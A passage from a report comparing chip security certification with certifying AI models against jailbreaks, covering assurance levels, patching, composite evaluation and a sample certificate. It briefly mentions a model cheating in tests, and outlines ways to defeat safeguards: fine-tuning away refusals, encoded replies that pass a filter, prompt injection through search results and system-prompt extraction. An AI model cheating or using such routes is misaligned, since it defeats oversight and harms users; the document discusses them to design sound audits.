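| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | As AAL-3, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception by a company with large resources | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

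The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were based on the assumption that companies, governments and donors would soon invest heavily in the necessary tools. The cost estimates are also very uncertain, but they put AAL-1 at about the cost of a typical Common Criteria evaluation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, which would remove the conflict of interest that economists criticise in chip evaluation.

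These levels are easy to confuse with AVA_VAN levels. A high AVA_VAN level means that a product resists capable attackers, whereas a high AAL means that an auditor looked closely and may have concluded that the company's safeguards are poor. An AAL is therefore more like an EAL. A buyer would need to know both, for example that a model's easiest known jailbreak took 30 expert hours to find, and that the search for it was part of an AAL-2 audit.

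Chip evaluators mostly worry about outsiders who attack the finished product, but auditors at the upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, worry that the developer itself may hide a training run, a dangerous model or an unfavourable test. They therefore check how the company uses its computing hardware and, at AAL-4, offer rewards to whistleblowers.

For the same reason, these audits cover a whole company. A Common Criteria certificate covers one product version. An AI audit that narrow could approve a company's well-protected public chatbot while the company runs a riskier model internally with fewer safeguards. But a company-wide conclusion is harder to state precisely and harder for a second auditor to reproduce. A customer choosing between two models may learn more from a narrow test of each.

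### Certify early or wait?

The practical case for starting now is that six companies will soon have external auditors and Illinois will require audits in 2028. If nobody sets rules for auditors first, the companies that pay them will largely decide what counts as an audit. Customers, insurers and governments would have to rely on those audits or on what developers say about themselves.

Supporters can also point out that chip specialists began scoring side-channel attacks before they had a complete theory of them. Much of the judgement that makes their scores consistent came from practice, and AI evaluators can only develop similar judgement by evaluating models. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends early trials of the higher assurance levels partly for this reason.

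Opponents can reply that chip evaluators started with a much easier target, because they could always tell whether they had recovered a key. A certificate issued after a weak test could do more harm than no certificate, because a hospital or bank might remove other protections, believing the model is safe.

An early standard may also lock in whatever is easy to measure. Developers would train their models to pass the official tests, and a committee that takes years to agree on a text could not keep up with new jailbreaks. Companies might also ask lawmakers for protection from lawsuits in exchange for passing an audit, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that granting broad protection for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

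Much of this disagreement depends on what the certificate would claim. A successful attack is useful evidence even when the science is new. If a laboratory jailbreaks a model in seven hours, nobody can claim that it takes a month, and a published score lets buyers compare that result with others. A failed attack is far weaker evidence, because another team might succeed the next day.

Laboratories could start by publishing scored attacks in dated test reports, and certification bodies could issue certificates for narrower claims, such as how well a company protects its weights. Before certifying that a model resists all jailbreaks that take less than a certain amount of effort, certification bodies would have to wait until independent laboratories testing the same model regularly find attacks of similar difficulty. They could start measuring this agreement now by sending one model to several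 laboratories and comparing the results.

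## Certifying a model that changes and is built into other products

Even if several laboratories agreed on how hard an AI model is to break, their result would apply only to the version they tested. Developers of hosted models often change the weights, instructions and filters, and customers build the models into their own products. Chip certification has rules for both situations, but those rules work only if the developer can show which parts of a product a change does not affect.

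### Maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment

A developer who changes a certified chip and wants to keep the certificate writes an impact analysis report. The report describes each change, identifies the design documents and tests it affects, and explains the consequences for security. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major. Under the European Commission's 2025 amendment to EUCC, a change is major if it may weaken the assurance that the certificate expresses.

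| Procedure | When it applies | Who tests | Result under EUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Minor change | Usually only the developer | The certificate stands, with a maintenance report added |
| Re-evaluation | Major change | A laboratory, reusing earlier results that still apply | A new certificate if the product passes |
| Re-assessment | Same product, but new attacks | The laboratory that did the original evaluation | The body confirms, extends, replaces or withdraws the certificate |

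CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops Common Criteria, sets out the international version of these procedures. Common Criteria lists a newer edition from February 2024. The 2021 edition states that maintenance provides no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate. A product can therefore go through several rounds of maintenance without new attack tests.

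Small changes can also add up to a major one. Japan's certification scheme, run by the agency IPA, asks developers to compare each new version with the first certified version as well as the most recent one. Approved maintenance doesn't extend the certificate's validity, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

Under the international rules of 2021, a certificate stays valid after a failed re-assessment if the sponsor agrees to publish the result, so that buyers can see the lower AVA_VAN level the product reached. If the sponsor keeps the result private, the certificate moves to the archive. EUCC is stricter and requires the certification body to withdraw the certificate after a failure, although the body may issue a new one with a different scope.

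### Small changes with large effects

The amount of code or circuitry that changes is a poor guide to the effect on security. Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2024) gives examples for smart cards:

| Change | Usual class | New attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| Code moves within the same memory | Minor, if analysis finds no side effects | None |
| A cryptographic library moves to a different memory | Major | A few checks, unless the laboratory has experience with similar changes |
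| Another factory makes the same chip | Major | Side-channel and fault attacks |
| The developer changes a mandatory security instruction for users | Major | Possibly a small set |
| One hardware block gains a function, and the developer generates a new layout for the whole chip | Major | Full testing |

In the last example, the chip may do almost exactly what it did before. But its signals now take different paths and different amounts of time, so it may leak differently, and the evaluators treat it as a completely new chip.

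### Patching or staying certified

When a security patch is released for a certified product, the operator must either install it and stop running the certified version, or wait and keep running software with a known flaw. Patel writes that certificate maintenance moves at the pace of the certification scheme, while patches move at the pace of exploits. The 2025 amendment lists a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so the most urgent patches need a re-evaluation.

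EUCC offers a partial solution. A developer can have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product, and then use that procedure in three situations set out by the European Commission:

- **The patch affects only functions outside the TOE.** The developer reports it to the certification body, and the certificate stays the same.
- **The patch makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance.** The developer sends it to the laboratory for review.
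- **The patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on security.** The developer sends it to the laboratory for re-evaluation but may deploy it in the meantime.

In each case the developer has five working days to report or submit the patch. A major change that fixes a newly discovered but less than critical flaw has to go through an ordinary review, so operators may wait longest for fixes of moderate importance. The procedure also can't help with devices that don't accept updates, such as the YubiKeys affected by EUCLEAK.

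For a critical flaw, it is usually better to deploy the patch before recertification. The patch may contain a mistake, but attackers can already use the original flaw.

### Suspension and withdrawal

A certificate holder who learns of a possible vulnerability must analyse its effect on the product, where applicable by calculating the attack potential. If only an attacker beyond the certified level could exploit the flaw, it counts as residual and the holder must monitor it. Otherwise the holder proposes a fix and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no fix is possible, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

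The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the holder works on a fix, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. The holder must tell buyers about the suspension and the reasons for it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A suspended certificate remains formally valid, but the holder can't advertise the product as certified.

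### Composite evaluation

Different companies usually make a smart card's chip and write its software. Composite evaluation lets each of them build on the previous company's certificate. According to ENISA (2024), one aim was to evaluate a platform once and then use it for several applications and customers. For a passport, the process might have three stages:

1. **Chip.** A laboratory attacks the chip and any cryptographic library that comes with it. It writes a report for the next evaluators, and the chip maker supplies instructions for using the chip securely.
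2. **Operating system.** A second laboratory checks that the operating system follows those instructions, then attacks the combination. It relies on the first laboratory's results for the chip itself and writes its own report.
3. **Passport application.** A third laboratory does the same for the application, using the report on the certified chip and operating system.

EUCC requires the laboratory that evaluated the lower layer to share relevant information with the laboratory evaluating the layer above. The certification bodies must do the same.

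The instructions are essential because misuse can make a secure component insecure, as apparently happened with the library in the Minerva case.

Evaluators also have to check how the companies work together. CCRA's *Requirements to perform Integrated Circuit Evaluations* (2006) describes a supply chain in which the card manufacturer generates the keys and the chip manufacturer puts them into the chip. A weakness in that handover could expose the keys even if each company's components were secure.

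ECSO (2022), an association of European cybersecurity organisations, sees a wider use for this approach in cloud systems and cars. It considers these so complex that they can be certified as a whole only by assembling certified components.

### How a flaw spreads upward

Suppose one certified chip supports five operating systems, and each operating system supports ten applications. That makes 56 certificates (1 + 5 + 50). If the first laboratory misses a flaw in the chip's library, the other 55 evaluations may all rely on its result without checking the library again. This kind of reuse helped the EUCLEAK flaw reach many certified products.

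A product built on a flawed component may not be vulnerable, because the application may never call the faulty function or the operating system may block the attack. Under EUCC, a certificate holder that finds a potential vulnerability affecting composite products must inform the holders of certificates that depend on its own. Each of them then has to work out whether its product is affected. The rule does not entitle companies that use the component in uncertified products to a warning.

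### Changes to an AI service

A hosted AI service consists of more than its weights. It usually has a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. It may also have filters and tools, such as a web search. The smart card rules suggest how a certification body might treat changes to each part:

| Change | Closest smart card example | Suggested treatment |
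|---|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned weights | A new layout for the whole chip | Major, with full testing |
| A compressed copy of the same weights | The same chip from another factory | Major, with tests comparing the two |
| A new system prompt | New mandatory security instructions | Major, unless it changes only approved details such as a company name |
| A retrained filter | A change to a security function | Major |
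| More entries on a filter's list of blocked phrases | A minor change agreed in advance | Minor |
| A new tool | A new application on the card | Major |

A chip developer can compare the source code of two versions and identify the parts that stayed the same. But training an AI model can change billions of weights at once, and nobody can reliably tell from the new weights which answers will change. Even a short edit to the prompt can change a model's behavior. In peralice's tests, adding one line sharply reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated.

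The developer of an AI model therefore has to show by testing that a change is harmless. Suppose a known jailbreak worked in 1% of attempts on the old version. Evaluators need about 3,800 attempts on each version to detect a rise to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the rise. A program can make these attempts cheaply, but they won't uncover jailbreaks that work only on the new version.

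Adding a phrase to a blocklist can only stop replies that would otherwise have reached the user. This may annoy legitimate users, but it shouldn't open a new route to a harmful answer. Retraining a filter is riskier because the new version may let through text that the old one blocked.

The smart card rules transfer worst to a model's tools. The Joint Interpretation Library treats an additional application on a payment card as a minor change if it follows the security instructions and has no side effects. This is reasonable because the card keeps its applications apart. But a language model with a web search tool reads the search results in the same stream of text as its instructions, which exposes it to prompt injection.

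The choice between patching and staying certified also depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. When a developer updates a hosted model, its customers have to use the new version unless the developer keeps the old one available. Users of an open-weight model can keep the certified version for as long as they like, but nobody can make them install a safer one.

### From base model to application

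An AI product can have layers, like a passport. One company trains a base model, the same company or another adds safeguards, and a different company builds an application. The laboratory that evaluates the base model could report the model's dangerous abilities and known jailbreaks to the laboratory that evaluates the next layer. It could also set conditions, such as forbidding customers to fine-tune the model or requiring a filter to check every reply.

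The comparison breaks down because an AI application can alter the behaviour of the layers below it. An operating system can use a chip badly, but it can't redesign the circuits. An application developer can undo properties that an earlier laboratory tested in several ways:

- **Fine-tuning.** Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals.
- **Search tools.** A search tool could supply dangerous material that the base model's developer had kept out of the training data, undoing the protection that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested.
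- **Processing after the filter.** An application might ask for replies in a code and decode them only after the filter has checked them.

Evidence of failure is therefore easier to reuse than evidence of success. If a jailbreak works on the base model, evaluators should assume it also works in the application until they have tried it there, but they still have to test the application even if the base model passes. Reuse would save less work than it does for chips, though evaluators would start with a list of likely attacks. They could also reuse results about how well the developer protects the weights, since changing the application doesn't normally affect that.

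A warning system like EUCC's would be valuable because one jailbreak could affect thousands of applications. The developer of a hosted base model might fix the problem in all of them within a day. But the fix would also change the model that every certified application uses, so each application would need at least a comparison test.

### What should the certificate cover?

Patel considers two ways to certify software that changes constantly. A certification body could certify the process that produces each version and test a sample of versions, or it could certify a small, stable core and let everything around it change. Patel finds that neither approach is workable yet.

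Common Criteria requirements are often lists, such as the ciphers a product supports, and evaluators check the entries one at a time. AI is also difficult to certify this way because nobody can list everything a model has learned to do. Patel cites a 2025 preprint by Lopez-Flores and Muñoz on keeping certification evidence up to date as learning systems change, but thinks the more basic questions of what to require of such systems and how to check it are still open.

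Certifying the process would show that a developer tests each release, but not how hard any release is to break. Certifying only a stable core would suit the hardware that protects the weights better than the model, whose behaviour depends on everything around it. For a claim about jailbreaks, the most defensible unit to certify is the complete service on a particular date, including its weights, system prompt, filters, tools and settings. That certificate would be precise but expire quickly.

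### A trial certificate

LabDesk is an invented chat assistant for university laboratories. It combines another company's hosted model with its own filter and a tool that searches a fixed collection of scientific papers. Its certificate might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the test | The laboratory found no universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons within the budget below | Now |
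| Claim about attackers | An outsider with the same budget would probably fail too | Not yet |
| Version | LabDesk 3.2, identified by digital fingerprints of its weights, system prompt, filter, tool code and paper collection | Now |
| Configuration | Standard customer settings, no fine-tuning and no other tools | Now |
| Assumed attacker knowledge | Public documents, the interface and the system prompt, but not the weights or the filter's code | Not yet |
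| Expert time | 480 hours, divided equally between two independent teams | Now |
| Queries | 200,000 | Now |
| Computing | 2,000 GPU hours | Now |
| Evaluator access | The weights at the developer's site, and a version with the filter off | Now |
| Pass rule | No single method succeeds on more than five of eight secret questions on the public service, however the evaluators found it | Now |
| Expiry | Six months after the tests | Not yet |
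| Events that void it | The list below | Now, except for secret theft of the weights |

A digital fingerprint is a short value calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the fingerprint. Evaluators can check the fingerprints at the developer's site. Customers can't easily confirm that the servers still run the same files, so the laboratory would have to make unannounced checks.

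The 480 hours of expert time equal the three person-months that ENISA expects for attacks on a new chip, at 160 hours a month, and are 16 times the 30 hours that one participant needed to break Anthropic's production system. Chip evaluators can extrapolate from a partial attack to a longer one, but AI evaluators have no accepted way to predict what a different team or method would find. The budget on the certificate therefore can't exceed what the laboratory used.

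Even within that budget, two failed searches are weak evidence about other attackers. Suppose every comparable team has the same chance p of finding a jailbreak in 240 hours. The chance that two independent teams both fail is (1 − p)², which is below 5% only if p is above about 78%. The test therefore rules out only success rates above about 78% with 95% confidence. Showing that p is below 10% at the same confidence level would take 29 failed searches, or almost 7,000 hours.

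The assumption about what attackers know counts as "not yet" because no test can show that the weights and the filter's code will stay secret. The certificate assumes that attackers know the system prompt, since users can often extract it from a model.

The pass rule and the scoring of answers follow Anthropic's bounty. Graders can apply both today, but nobody can yet measure how much real harm answers with a given score would cause.

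The six-month figure is a guess. A laboratory could base it on evidence by keeping a copy of LabDesk 3.2 and attacking it again every few months with the latest tools. The results would show how quickly the budget needed for a successful attack falls.

The certificate would become void if any of these events occurred:

- the developer changes the weights, retrains the filter or turns it off
- the developer changes the system prompt beyond the approved details
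- the developer adds a tool or lets the search tool reach other material
- customers gain the ability to fine-tune the model
- someone publishes or steals the weights

If a newly published jailbreak made the service fail the pass rule, the certificate would be suspended instead. The developer could deploy a fix immediately, as EUCC allows for critical flaws, and would have 42 days for the repaired service to pass a new test. If the fix required new weights or a retrained filter, LabDesk would need a new certificate.
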